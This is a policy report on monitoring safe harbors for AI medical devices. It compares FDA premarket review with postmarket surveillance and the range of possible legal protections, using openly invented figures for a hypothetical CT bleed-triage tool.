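# Safe harbors that trade legal protection for ongoing monitoring of deployed AI

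## What a monitoring safe harbor is

A monitoring safe harbor is a rule that protects the developer or user of an AI system from certain legal consequences as long as that party monitors the system in use, reports its failures and tests it at the sites that use it. Much of the US discussion concerns medicine. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical devices, including software, before they go on sale, and has put most of its effort into that review. Under a monitoring safe harbor, a government would grant some relief from that review or from lawsuits in return for a continuing record of how the system performs on real patients.

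### Between immunity and duty

*What Is a Safe Harbor?*, a reference page by the law firm Winston & Strawn, defines a safe harbor in the usual way, as a provision that protects against liability or another penalty when certain conditions are met. The standard example is Section 512 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act. Under it, a website that hosts its users' files does not owe damages for infringing ones if it meets conditions such as taking a file down once the rights holder complains.

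Plain immunity has no such conditions. GitHub's *Safe harbors for software collaboration, part 1* (2020) describes Section 512 alongside Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which keeps US courts from treating a platform as the publisher of what its users post. The platform keeps this protection whether it moderates those posts well, badly or not at all, with exceptions such as federal crimes and intellectual property. It owes the public no information in exchange.

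Under a plain duty to monitor, a firm must provide information and gets nothing in return. For example, Section 522 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act lets the FDA order a manufacturer to collect and analyze data on a device already on the market, and disobeying the order is a violation. However, Coleman and Pencina (2025) report in *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance* that the FDA has described its authority here as limited and has acknowledged that it lacks the resources to expand such surveillance much. They conclude that manufacturers and hospitals will need incentives to contribute voluntarily. A government can offer legal protection as one such incentive.

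Joining a safe harbor is voluntary, and leaving it is not an offense. The US health department's Office of Inspector General (OIG) explained this when it added safe harbors to the rules on kickbacks, which are illegal payments for referring patients in federal health programs. People whose business arrangements fell outside the new safe harbors asked for time to restructure them. The OIG answered that "this regulation does not make conduct illegal." An arrangement outside the safe harbors was as lawful or unlawful as before. Likewise, an AI developer that misses a reporting deadline would lose the safe harbor's protection and be subject to ordinary law, under which a patient could sue it but might not win.

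The drafters of a safe harbor decide how much protection a firm loses when it breaks a condition. The *RISE Act of 2025*, a U.S. Senate bill from Senator Cynthia Lummis, would make AI developers immune from civil claims over errors that arise when a licensed professional, such as a doctor or a lawyer, uses the product to serve a client. Before deployment, the developer must publish a model card (a technical description of the product's training data, tests and limits) and the model specification (the instructions that shape the product's behavior, including those that users never see). It must also give professionals clear documentation of known failures. It must update these documents within 30 days of releasing a new version or discovering a new and material failure mode. A developer that misses the deadline loses its immunity only if the missing update causes harm. The bill never protects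 recklessness or willful misconduct.

The bill offers a safe harbor but, unlike a monitoring safe harbor, doesn't require developers to look for failures. They must disclose what they know, and the 30 days for a new failure start when they discover it, so a developer that never looks for failures has nothing to disclose. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) takes a similar approach for the most advanced AI models. According to Tolomia's *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits* (2026), SB3444 would protect developers from suits over catastrophic harm if they did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly and had published safety and transparency reports.

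### Who gives what

This report illustrates the bargain with an invented product and invented figures, which later calculations also use. A company sells software that looks for bleeding in the brain on CT scans of the head and moves suspicious scans to the top of the radiologist's reading list. The company tested it before sale on 1,200 scans, 300 of which showed a bleed, and the software flagged 92% of those 300. It now runs in 200 hospitals on 1,000,000 scans a year, 5% of which show a bleed.

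| | Premarket test | One year, all 200 hospitals | One year, average hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scans | 1,200 | 1,000,000 | 5,000 |
| Scans with a bleed | 300 | 50,000 | 250 |
| Bleeds flagged, at 92% | 276 | 46,000 | 230 |
| Bleeds missed, at 92% | 24 | 4,000 | 20 |

Only the test column contains measured flags and misses. The hospital columns are based on the assumption that the 92% holds in daily use, which nobody can know without checking.

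The developer can change the software and compare hospitals, but it usually does not see what happened to the patient. The hospital, as the deploying site, has the scan, the radiologist's final report and the record of how the illness progressed. Any count of missed bleeds therefore depends on the hospitals, even where the law addresses only the developer. The regulator receives the reports and, together with the legislature, provides the legal protection. The fourth party is the injured person, here a patient whose bleed the tool missed and whose scan waited in the queue while the bleeding continued.

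What this patient gives up depends on the kind of protection. If it only relaxes the regulator's requirements, the patient may still sue, but the tool used in their care went through fewer checks. If it is a liability shield, which protects against paying damages to injured people, the patient loses the claim and personally gets nothing in return, since the better record of failures benefits later patients.

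A liability shield may also deprive the public of some safety data. Sharkey (2024), in *A Products Liability Framework for AI*, argues that lawsuits reveal risks while regulators are still working out what to require, because injured people come forward with evidence. Coleman and Pencina list fear of liability among manufacturers' reasons to join a voluntary surveillance scheme. A broad shield would remove the evidence from lawsuits and weaken manufacturers' motive to collect surveillance data, so the monitoring conditions would have to make up for both.

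*Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that healthcare provider groups are lobbying the FDA to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of devices that use generative AI. The groups argue that the makers are best equipped to evaluate these devices. A safe harbor that protected only developers would shift responsibility toward doctors and hospitals, since a patient with no claim against the developer may still have one against them.

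### The check before sale

Premarket review means any official check that a product must pass before sale. For US medical devices there are three main routes.

According to the FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* page, a maker seeking 510(k) clearance, named after a section of the statute, has to show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market, meaning that it is as safe and effective. De Novo classification is for new kinds of device that have low to moderate risk and no equivalent on the market. Premarket approval (PMA) is for the highest risk class and demands the most evidence. The FDA's *Premarket Approval (PMA)* page describes it as the agency's "most stringent" application, in which the maker must supply enough valid scientific evidence to assure the FDA that the device is safe and effective for its intended use.

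Sharkey gives an average of 20 hours for reviewing a 510(k) submission and 1,200 hours for a PMA, though the figures come from her own 2009 article and predate most AI devices. Unlike a 510(k) clearance, a PMA blocks most injury claims under state law, which lawyers call preemption.

AI products have used all three. The FDA granted a PMA in 1995 to PAPNET, a system for rechecking cervical smears, and a De Novo classification in 2018 to IDx-DR, which detects diabetic eye disease on its own. Radiology software mostly goes through 510(k). Carey, in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*, counts at least 255 such clearances for radiology AI in 2025. The invented CT tool is triage and notification software, a device type that also goes through 510(k). So for most such products, the check in dispute is a comparison with an older product, usually supported by a test on stored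 scans and seldom by a trial on patients.

### The case for watching after sale

Postmarket surveillance is the collection and analysis of data on a product's performance and harms once it is in use. Sharkey argues for giving it more weight, beginning with the example of drugs. Even after three phases of clinical trials, relatively little is known about how a drug acts in the much larger and more varied population that will take it, and doctors and patients find out through use. Her point also applies to the CT tool. A test on 1,200 scans with 300 bleeds cannot cover every scanner, scanning routine and patient group in 200 hospitals that together see 50,000 bleeds a year.

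Software also changes in ways that pills do not. Developers update it, and some systems keep learning from new data. At first, the FDA authorized only "locked" algorithms, whose code and outputs do not change with use, because any change would probably have required a new review.

A system's performance can change even when its code is locked. Drift is a change in performance over time because the system's inputs, its users or the system itself have changed. Suppose that many of the 200 hospitals replace their scanners, that the new images differ slightly from those in the tool's training data, and that the detection rate falls from 92% to 88%. The software is the same and the premarket test result is no less correct, but the tool now misses 6,000 bleeds a year instead of 4,000.

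Coleman and Pencina raise the separate problem that some AI devices give different outputs for the same input. Because this may show only long after sale, they regard premarket validation as necessary but not sufficient. Their plan concentrates on devices that combine variable output with a medium or high risk of harm. Some of these would undergo repeat tests, at lengthening intervals, on the data the maker used for the original review. For others, hospitals would collect errors and safety events from live use. Repeat tests on the original data alone would not catch the scanner problem, since those images came from the old scanners. The plan allows hospitals to supply their own data, and catching a problem like this one would depend on their doing so.

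### The case for review first

A test on stored scans can expose a bad tool before it reaches anyone, while surveillance can detect failures only after they reach patients. Suppose the CT tool had found only 75% of bleeds. The premarket test would have shown about 75 misses among 300 old scans, without harming any patient. In the 200 hospitals, the tool would have missed 12,500 bleeds a year. Even if monitoring had stopped it after one month, it would already have missed bleeds in about 1,000 patients.

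The FDA defended review in detail in April 2026, in response to a petition from Harrison.ai, a company that makes radiology software. Harrison.ai wanted the agency to let makers of four types of radiology AI, including triage tools, skip 510(k) review under certain conditions. In exchange, the makers would monitor their products after sale, disclose more about them and train users. The proposal was effectively a monitoring safe harbor, with relief from review as the protection. Harrison.ai filed the petition on October 22, 2025, and it drew more than 45 comments, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*. Carey adds that most of the comments opposed it.

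The FDA refused. It objected that each maker would have judged the risk of its own device and the adequacy of its own monitoring plan, while the agency would have had no way to evaluate the plans. It also rejected the claim that radiologists readily notice when such software goes wrong. In Carey's account of the decision letter, the FDA answered that a wrong output may lead to a misdiagnosis before the patient's true condition is known. On a screening mammogram, for instance, a doctor may need a biopsy to tell a true alarm from a false one. The FDA also noted that over several years it had put on hold every application it eventually cleared under one product code for computer-aided detection or diagnosis, in each case partly because of faults in the performance testing or its results. Many of those applications came from makers that already held an authorization for a similar product.

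Those holds are good evidence that reviewers catch mistakes by experienced firms, but they cover a single product code, and a faulty application does not prove that the product is dangerous. Hidden errors are a problem for monitoring too, because a program has trouble counting failures when nobody learns the truth at the time of care. This problem is smaller for the CT tool than for mammography. A radiologist eventually reads every scan, so most missed flags come to light when the report describes a bleed. The count still omits bleeds that both the tool and the radiologist miss.

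In August 2026 the FDA raised a version of the trade it had turned down in April, this time for devices that use generative AI. Lenz (2026) explains in *Regulating a Moving Target* that the agency's device center is considering whether to accept greater uncertainty before sale in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. The monitoring might consist of periodic benchmark tests, clinicians' review of sampled outputs and checks for declining performance. None of this is policy. On the page for its *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the FDA describes the paper as a basis for discussion only and leaves open whether existing law would permit its approaches. Lenz, a specialist in device regulation, is cautious about the prospects because older FDA guidance already allowed data collected after sale to settle remaining questions about a device's effectiveness,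 and in her experience the agency has been reluctant to make that trade. However, its TEMPO pilot now tries something close to it with certain digital health products.

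## Deciding what counts as better safety data

A regulator that accepts more uncertainty before sale in return for monitoring needs a way to tell whether the monitoring produces useful data. Counting reports is not enough, because a program can gather thousands of them a year without showing whether a product fails more often than it used to. Seven properties determine how useful safety data are, whether they come from a premarket study or from daily use.

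Data should cover the range of patients, equipment and staff where the product is used, with enough cases to reveal rare failures. They should also include the total number of uses or relevant cases, so that readers can calculate a failure rate. Forty missed bleeds in a year would be a good result for the hypothetical CT tool if its hospitals saw 1,000 bleeds, but a very bad one if they saw 100. The outcome of every case should be confirmed, including those the tool didn't flag. The data should also include a comparison group, because the harm from a missed bleed depends on how long the patient would have waited without the tool.

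The sooner data arrives, the fewer patients a fault reaches before anyone acts. Independence from the maker matters because whoever picks and counts the cases can bias the result without lying. Public access lets hospitals compare products and outsiders redo the calculations. Some of these aims conflict (confirming outcomes takes time, for instance), so a regulator will have to rank them. The denominator and the confirmed outcome should come first, because a failure rate can't be calculated without them.

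### What 1,200 scans can establish

The CT tool's premarket test does well on both, because the company knows how many scans it ran and which of them showed a bleed. Its estimate is still uncertain. A detection rate of 92% on 300 bleeds has a standard error of √(0.92 × 0.08 / 300), or about 1.6 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of about 89% to 95%. The 200 hospitals see 50,000 bleeds a year, so at those rates the tool would miss between about 2,500 and 5,500 of them.

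The interval accounts only for chance variation in sampling. It assumes that the 300 bleeds are representative of bleeds at the hospitals, which the test can't confirm. The interval is also much wider for small subgroups. If 30 of the bleeds came from one make of scanner and the tool flagged 28 of them, the interval for that scanner would run from about 79% to 98%.

Rare failures are even harder to measure. Suppose the software can malfunction in a way that drops a scan from the reading list, and that this never happened in the test. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no malfunction in 1,200 scans is (1 − p)¹²⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/1,200, or 0.25%. This is an example of the rule of three: after n cases without an event, the upper end of the 95% interval for its rate is roughly 3/n. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* gives the rule for samples larger than 30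 and warns against concluding from zero events that a treatment is harmless. The CT tool could drop no scans in the test and still drop 2,500 a year in use.

To lower that ceiling to ten a year, the company would need 300,000 scans without a malfunction. No premarket test of this kind includes nearly that many, but the 200 hospitals together run that number in less than four months. This is the best statistical argument for monitoring products in use, though it holds only if somebody would notice each dropped scan.

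### What the files for AI devices contain

Real premarket files often contain less data than the invented one. Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025) reviewed the FDA's public decision summaries for 691 AI devices that reached the market between 1995 and July 2023 in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*. Fewer than half of the summaries gave a sample size, and the median among those that did was 300. By the rule of three, a study of 300 cases without a serious malfunction can't rule out a true rate as high as 1%. Only 18% of the summaries gave the number of study sites, with a median of four, and 24% reported sensitivity, the share of true cases that the device detects. Only three of the 691 summaries reported patient outcomes.

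Files for devices from 2021 onward included efficacy results more often than earlier files did (36% against 24%), but included safety assessment results less often (13% against 37%). *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) covers the 168 devices authorized in 2024. Only 29% of the summaries for those devices gave both sensitivity and specificity (the share of healthy cases that a device correctly identifies as healthy), and 15.5% reported race or ethnicity.

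Hospitals won't find much more about particular groups of patients outside the FDA's files. *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI* (2026) covers 545 validation studies of radiology products. Only 77 reported both the size of a subgroup defined by age, sex or ethnicity and the product's performance in that subgroup.

In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) searched for trials of every AI device on the FDA's list up to December 2025. They found registered trials for 34 of the 1,357 devices. Industry sponsored 32 of these trials, and three measured patient outcomes such as death, serious illness or readmission. Of the 1,059 radiology devices, three had a registered trial.

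The figure of 34 is probably too low, because the team collected trial numbers from the FDA's own summary pages and would have missed most trials that hospitals ran after clearance. Gaps in a public summary also don't prove gaps in the review, since FDA staff see test reports that the public doesn't. Abulibdeh and colleagues grant that missing publications need not mean poor oversight. Premarket files for AI devices therefore clearly fail on public access and on coverage of real patients, but outsiders can't tell how far they fail on the rest.

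### Why reports alone cannot show a decline

Once a medical device is on the market, the FDA relies mainly on passive reporting, in which it waits for others to send reports in. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes the rules. Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and any malfunction that would be likely to cause either if it recurred. They normally have 30 days to do so, or five when the public needs urgent protection. The reports go into a public database called MAUDE.

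The number of reports about the CT tool in a year is the number of scans multiplied by the share that show a bleed, the share of those bleeds that the tool misses, and the capture rate, which is the share of harmful events that are reported to the collecting body. The capture rate here is 5%, an invented figure, though studies of drug harms have measured rates about that low.

| | Scans a year | Detection rate | Bleeds missed | Capture rate | Reports |
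|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1,000,000 | 92% | 4,000 | 5% | 200 |
| Detection falls | 1,000,000 | 85% | 7,500 | 5% | 375 |
| Use doubles | 2,000,000 | 92% | 8,000 | 5% | 400 |
| Staff report more | 1,000,000 | 92% | 4,000 | 10% | 400 |

An official who sees reports climb from 200 to nearly 400 can't tell from that alone whether the tool got worse, was used more, or drew news coverage that prompted more reporting. Dividing by the number of scans accounts for greater use. Reports per million scans stay at 200 when use doubles and rise to 375 when detection falls, but they also rise, to 400, when staff become more diligent about reporting. The number of scans is therefore necessary, but it isn't enough unless someone also measures the capture rate. Without that measurement, a decline in the tool could also go unnoticed, because if detection fell to 85% while tired staff let the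 capture rate slip to 2.7%, reports would stay at about 200.

Drug regulators have drawn the same conclusion. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, official guidance advises companies against using rates of spontaneous reports to state how common a side effect is. For side effects found only after a drug goes on sale, the guidance recommends the rule of three instead.

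MAUDE's data on AI devices are poorer than the invented example. Babic and colleagues linked 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 to a set of 823 devices. More than 98% of the reports concerned fewer than five of these devices, mainly a system for identifying microbes and a home blood glucose meter. The makers of those devices may have bad products, many customers, or conscientious reporting departments, but it is impossible to tell which without figures on use. None of the reports gave the location of the event, and 32% did not give its date. Two reports were classed as deaths, and in both cases the family had not connected the death with the device.

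The categories also fit AI badly. A tool can do worse at a hospital whose patients differ from its training data without breaking the way a pump does. Babic and colleagues argue that the FDA's notion of a malfunction doesn't describe such problems well. A radiologist who finds one bleed that the tool missed has no particular reason to consider it reportable, since the maker never promised that the tool would catch them all. A fall in the detection rate from 92% to 85% consists entirely of such misses.

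### Recalls as a test of premarket review

If weak premarket evidence lets bad devices through, they might be recalled later. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI devices with the FDA's recall database. Sixty devices accounted for 182 recalls, and 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, about twice the share for 510(k) devices in general. Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% interval 1.6 to 4.7). A spokesperson for the US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that the agency could not confirm the numbers.

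The link between missing validation and recalls is weaker than it looks. Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls. A widely used device gives people more chances to discover a fault, and Lee and colleagues had no figures on use. Their analysis also didn't separate pure software from machines that contain software. Their list of causes includes physical and biochemical hazards, which a program for reading scans is unlikely to produce.

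*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) did make that separation. Among the 903 devices studied, makers recalled 12.1% of those combining hardware and software but only 2.1% of the standalone programs. The raw recall rate was 7.8% for devices without a clinical performance study and 2.6% for devices with one, but the gap was much smaller after adjustment for hardware and other features. For a typical radiology device with hardware, the estimated one-year risk of recall was 4.9% without a study and 3.7% with one, and the uncertainty around each estimate was far larger than the difference between them.

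Better testing may still prevent some recalls. But recalls have the same weakness as passive reports, because a company recalls a product only after somebody notices a fault. A slow loss of accuracy that nobody measures produces no recall, so a regulator that used recalls to compare premarket review with monitoring would favor whichever approach did less to find faults.

### Going out to look

In active surveillance, investigators decide in advance whom to follow and then establish each person's outcome. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* did this for an inhaled painkiller after its authorization. The investigators planned for 1,250 patients, which they thought they could recruit within two years. By the rule of three, finding no liver problems among 1,250 patients would have put the true rate below 2.4 per 1,000. But they expected about 16 cases, because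 some emergency patients have liver problems with or without the drug. To separate the drug's effect from this background rate, they added a control group of similar size from the same period and a larger one from another period.

The CT tool could have something similar at modest cost. Suppose 20 of the 200 hospitals compare every final radiology report with the tool's flags. Together they see about 417 bleeds a month. If the tool's detection rate fell from 92% to 85%, the number it missed each month would rise from about 33 to about 63. That count typically varies by only five or six by chance, so the drop in detection would be clear after one month. Passive reports from all 200 hospitals might never reveal it. Investigators would still have to recheck a sample of the scans that both the tool and the radiologist had passed as clear.

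The three kinds of evidence score as follows. The entries describe usual practice, and a determined regulator could improve several of them.

| | Premarket study | Passive reports | Active surveillance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real users and rare events | Weak: a few sites, often stored cases | Wide reach, patchy capture | Strong if the sites vary |
| Known denominator | Yes | No | Yes |
| Confirmed outcomes | Yes, for the test cases | Seldom | Yes, if sites share their records |
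| Comparison group | Possible, sometimes an older product | None | Possible, seldom randomized |
| Speed | Before any patient is exposed, but delays sale | Quick for a dramatic fault, blind to a slow one | Weeks to years after exposure begins |
| Independence from the maker | Low, apart from the regulator's review | Low, as makers must investigate and report | Depends on who runs it |
| Public access | A summary, often incomplete | Public, with many blank fields | Depends on the terms |

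A monitoring safe harbor that only produced more passive reports would give the regulator worse data than the 1,200-scan test on nearly every line of the table except reach. To beat the test, it has to create active surveillance, which is now scarce for devices. *The Regulation of Uncertainty* (Coleman and Pencina, 2025) points out that the FDA's power to order studies under Section 522 has led to fewer than ten a year over the past decade. The last two lines of the table, independence and publication, are negotiable, so a legislature can make them conditions of the safe harbor.

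### Testing first or learning later

Testing before sale also harms patients, since it keeps good products from those who need them. Economists have tried to work out how much testing should happen before sale and how much should be learned afterward.

Grennan and Town (2020), in *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, studied coronary stents, the small mesh tubes that hold heart arteries open, from 2004 to 2013. The European Union asked makers to show that a stent was safe and performed as intended. The United States also asked for proof of effectiveness, which usually meant large randomized trials. European doctors had 39 stents available on average and American doctors had 11, and stents that reached both markets arrived in the US ten months later. In return, American doctors had better evidence, with a median of 1,313 trial patients per product, against 280 in Europe.

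Many stents went on sale in Europe while their American trials were still running, so Grennan and Town could observe how European hospitals responded to the results. Use of these stents grew and became steadier over time, as one would expect if doctors were learning from the trials and disliked uncertainty. Stents without an American trial showed neither pattern, even though European hospitals were implanting them throughout.

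Grennan and Town quantify this with a model in which each source of information adds to the precision of what doctors know about a new stent (one divided by the variance of their remaining uncertainty). Precision starts at about 10. European testing adds about 19, and each further month of American-style trials adds 1.6. A month of ordinary hospital use adds an estimated 0.0, meaning they detected no learning from use alone. They don't find this surprising, since nobody was systematically linking stents to patients' outcomes.

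Given those rates, the best policy was to require trials 16 or 17 months longer than Europe did. That would have raised total surplus, meaning the value to patients and firms after the costs of testing, by 4% to 6%. American policy was statistically indistinguishable from this optimum. But if ordinary use had been as informative as a trial, and free, the best policy would have required no additional trials, and surplus would have been up to 18% higher than under the best policy that relied on premarket trials alone. The optimal trial gets longer as learning from use becomes less precise.

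Advocates of monitoring can fairly cite the 18% if they also state its conditions. The calculation keeps the European tests in place. Without any testing, doctors in the model implant about half as many stents because they no longer trust them. The calculation also assumes that firms know no more about quality than the specialists who buy from them, and it leaves out any effect of the rules on early research.

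Whether the result carries over to AI depends on the product. The extra months of a stent trial go mostly into recruiting patients, whereas a test on stored scans needs no recruits and delays sale much less, which favors more testing. But when the model assumed half as much uncertainty about new products, the best amount of extra testing fell to a month or less. A triage tool that closely resembles existing ones may be such a case. If hospital buyers can't judge software as well as cardiologists judge stents, that is a reason to be cautious about testing less.

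How easily a decision can be reversed also matters. Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2024), in *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control*, analyze activities that are hard to undo and whose harm becomes visible only once they are under way. A triage tool is easier to switch off than merged companies are to break up, at least until a radiology department has cut its staff in reliance on the tool. Easy reversal favors learning later, although it does nothing for the patients already harmed. A middle course is to release a product to a few users first. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, recommend that the regulator choose between immediate release and a limited trial, then use the trial's results to decide whether to release the system or withdraw it. In their model this works better than taxing harmful systems, because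 developers and regulators disagree about the risks and the regulator can't observe what developers expect. For the CT tool, a limited trial might start with the 20 hospitals that check every flag.

Whether injured patients should be able to sue remains an open question. *Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2018) includes lawsuits in its model of the same problem. A product is either good or bad, and everyone shares a belief about how likely it is to be good. The firm pays for tests before sale, gives up if the belief falls to a lower threshold, and starts selling if it rises to an upper one. Evidence keeps arriving after that, possibly at a different pace, and the product is withdrawn if the belief falls to a third threshold between the other two. Learning after sale has no direct cost, but a bad product does harm for as long as it stays on the market. The firm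 earns the same whether the product is good or bad, so without regulation it would sell at once and never withdraw.

The best policy depends on how much of a good product's benefit goes to people other than the firm. If none does, making the firm pay for all the harm a bad product causes is enough. If the outside benefit is modest, the regulator should set the approval and withdrawal thresholds at their ideal levels and use some liability to stop firms from spending too long on doubtful products. If it is large, firms test too few products, so the regulator should remove liability and be more lenient about both approval and withdrawal. A tool that gets bleeding patients treated hours sooner could well belong in this group, which makes the model one of the better theoretical arguments for a liability shield.

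The model assumes, however, that all evidence becomes public as soon as it exists. Henry and colleagues think this is reasonable for drugs, because the law requires firms to disclose trial results and side effects. For AI devices, the evidence after sale is in hospital records that nobody has to compare with the software's output. In the hypothetical case where detection falls to 85%, the regulator hears of only 375 of the 7,500 misses, so the model gives little support for a shield until much more of that evidence becomes public.

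## Choosing the legal protection to offer

The protection in a monitoring safe harbor can range from a promise to keep reports confidential to complete immunity from lawsuits. A regulator such as the FDA can relax its own enforcement on its own authority. It can't take away a patient's right to sue, which usually comes from state law, so the stronger protections need an act of Congress or a state legislature.

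### From confidential reports to full immunity

The mildest protection is confidentiality, which keeps a firm's reports from the public, the courts or both. An agency can withhold reports from the public as far as public-records law allows, but keeping them out of a trial generally takes a statute. Congress has passed one for hospitals. When a hospital reports a device injury to the FDA, nobody may use the report in a private lawsuit unless the hospital knew it was false. The patient can still sue and still has the medical record, but may lose evidence of a pattern. A log showing that the hypothetical CT tool had missed 15% of bleeds for six months is stronger evidence of negligence than a single missed bleed, which can look like bad luck. Confidentiality can also defeat the purpose of the safe harbor by hiding the data from other hospitals. A legislature can limit that damage by requiring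 publication of failure rates and protecting only the individual reports.

Enforcement discretion is a regulator's statement that it will not enforce a requirement for now. For decades, the FDA applied it to most tests that laboratories develop for their own use. An agency can withdraw such a statement as easily as it issued it, and the statement doesn't bind state officials or private plaintiffs.

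An agency can also reduce the penalties for firms that report their own violations. Under the Environmental Protection Agency's audit policy, a company that discloses a violation within 21 days, corrects it and meets the other conditions can escape the punitive part of the fine entirely if it found the violation through systematic auditing. If it found the violation some other way, the reduction is 75%. The difference rewards companies for looking, and an AI regulator could copy it. (Utah's AI office negotiates reduced penalties with individual companies.)

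The remaining protections apply in court. Under a presumption of due care, judges and juries assume that a firm was careful if it met the conditions, unless the injured person proves otherwise. A plaintiff who alleges negligence already has to prove carelessness, so the presumption mainly helps the firm in close cases. It doesn't help against claims that don't depend on carelessness.

A defense in court is stronger. The firm has to prove that it met the conditions, but if it does, the claim fails. Ohio's Data Protection Act of 2018 gives businesses such a defense against tort claims over data breaches if they maintained a written security program that reasonably conformed to a recognized framework.

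A cap on damages lets injured people sue but limits how much they can recover, so the most badly injured lose the most. Congress used one in the SAFETY Act of 2002, which limits the liability of sellers of approved anti-terrorism technology to the amount of insurance the government requires them to carry. The required insurance does provide money to pay claims up to the cap.

Full immunity takes away injured people's right to sue. Under the PREP Act of 2005, for example, people can't sue the makers of covered drugs, vaccines and devices used in a declared health emergency, except over willful misconduct. The act also provides for a fund that compensates people with serious injuries. A legislature that gave AI developers immunity could set up a similar fund for patients who lost their right to sue.

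To compare these protections using invented figures, suppose that a patient whose bleed the CT tool missed has losses of $2 million and a 40% chance of winning a suit against the developer. The claim is then worth $800,000 on average. Suppose also that confidentiality reduces the chance of winning to 30%, a presumption reduces it to 25%, the developer can prove its defense in 80% of cases, and the cap is $500,000.

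| Protection | Who can grant it | Whom it binds | What the injured person loses | Average value of the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | Agency in part, legislature in full | Officials, and courts if a statute covers evidence | Evidence of a pattern | $600,000 |
| Enforcement discretion | Agency | In practice, only that agency | The benefit of the unenforced rule | $800,000 |
| Reduced penalties | Agency or legislature | The authority that imposes the fine | Some deterrence | $800,000 |
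| Presumption of due care | Legislature | Courts | Close cases | $500,000 |
| Defense in court | Legislature | Courts | The claim, if the firm met the conditions | $160,000 |
| Capped damages | Legislature | Courts | Everything above the cap | $200,000 |
| Full immunity | Legislature | Courts | The claim | $0 |

The usual ranking of protections from weak to strong doesn't match how much the patient loses under each. Confidentiality costs this patient $200,000, while enforcement discretion and reduced penalties leave the claim at its full value. The cap leaves the patient slightly more than the defense does, but a cap of $250,000 would leave only $100,000. Drafters therefore need to estimate typical losses and chances of winning to know how much they are asking patients to give up.

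### The shield that premarket approval already carries

Some medical device makers already have protection from lawsuits because their devices went through premarket review. Sreekumar and Horton's *Liability and Preemption in the New Regulatory Framework of Data Driven Healthcare* traces this protection to 1976, when Congress extended the FDA's authority over devices amid a wave of injury suits and new state regulations. The law bars states from imposing safety requirements on a device that are "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones. Courts apply this to jury verdicts as well as statutes, since a verdict that a device needed a better design in effect requires one. How much the law blocks depends on what the FDA required of the device, as two Supreme Court cases against the manufacturer Medtronic show.

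Lora Lohr needed emergency surgery when her Medtronic pacemaker failed in 1990. She blamed a defective lead, the wire that connects the pacemaker to the heart, and sued under Florida law. Medtronic argued that federal law blocked her claims, but in *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court let them proceed. The FDA had cleared the pacemaker through its 510(k) process because it was equivalent to an older device. The agency had not found it safe or required a particular design, and the federal rules on manufacturing and labeling applied to devices of all kinds. A Florida jury could therefore find the pacemaker defective without contradicting any federal requirement specific to it.

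Charles Riegel was injured in 1996 when a Medtronic catheter burst while his doctor was using it to widen a coronary artery. The doctor had inflated it beyond the pressure given on the label. This device had a PMA, so the FDA had reviewed its design, labeling and manufacture, and Medtronic had to make it almost exactly as the approved application described. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Court found that the federal government had therefore set requirements for the catheter, and that Riegel's state claims would impose different or additional ones. A jury that demanded a safer design would have been overruling the FDA, so the Court held that the claims were barred.

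*Riegel* still allows parallel claims, in which a patient seeks damages under state law for the maker's violation of a federal requirement. For example, a patient could sue over a catheter that the maker had not built to its approved specifications.

Devices with special controls, which are federal requirements written for one type of device, fall between the two cases. Sreekumar and Horton cite lower courts that have found these controls specific enough to block some claims. In *Papike v. Tambrands* (1997), a federal appeals court rejected a claim over the warnings on tampons because the FDA had prescribed what they must cover. Triage software like the CT tool also has special controls on its testing and labeling. Its maker could argue that they block a suit over the wording of a warning, but would have a harder time blocking one over the design of the algorithm. Sreekumar and Horton suggest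 that even nonbinding FDA guidance affects which claims survive. That is a broad reading, and *Lohr* remains the starting point for 510(k) devices.

### Would a monitoring route block lawsuits?

Suppose the FDA let the CT tool skip 510(k) review on condition that its maker monitored it in 20 hospitals. Under the reasoning in *Lohr*, a patient could sue over the tool's design, because the FDA would have set no design requirement that a verdict could contradict. A suit over the monitoring itself is harder to predict. If the FDA required monthly checks of this type of tool, a patient who argued that the maker should have checked weekly would be seeking to add to the FDA's requirement, and a court might dismiss the claim. But the patient could answer that the monthly checks weren't a requirement, because the maker joined the scheme voluntarily. The Supreme Court has not decided that point.

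So replacing review with monitoring would not by itself protect a developer from most injury claims. A maker that moved from a PMA to a lighter route would probably lose the protection it had, so some companies might choose the heavier review. This is a reasonable exchange for patients, who regain the right to sue when the FDA checks less. If Congress wants a monitoring route to block lawsuits, it should specify in the statute which claims are blocked.

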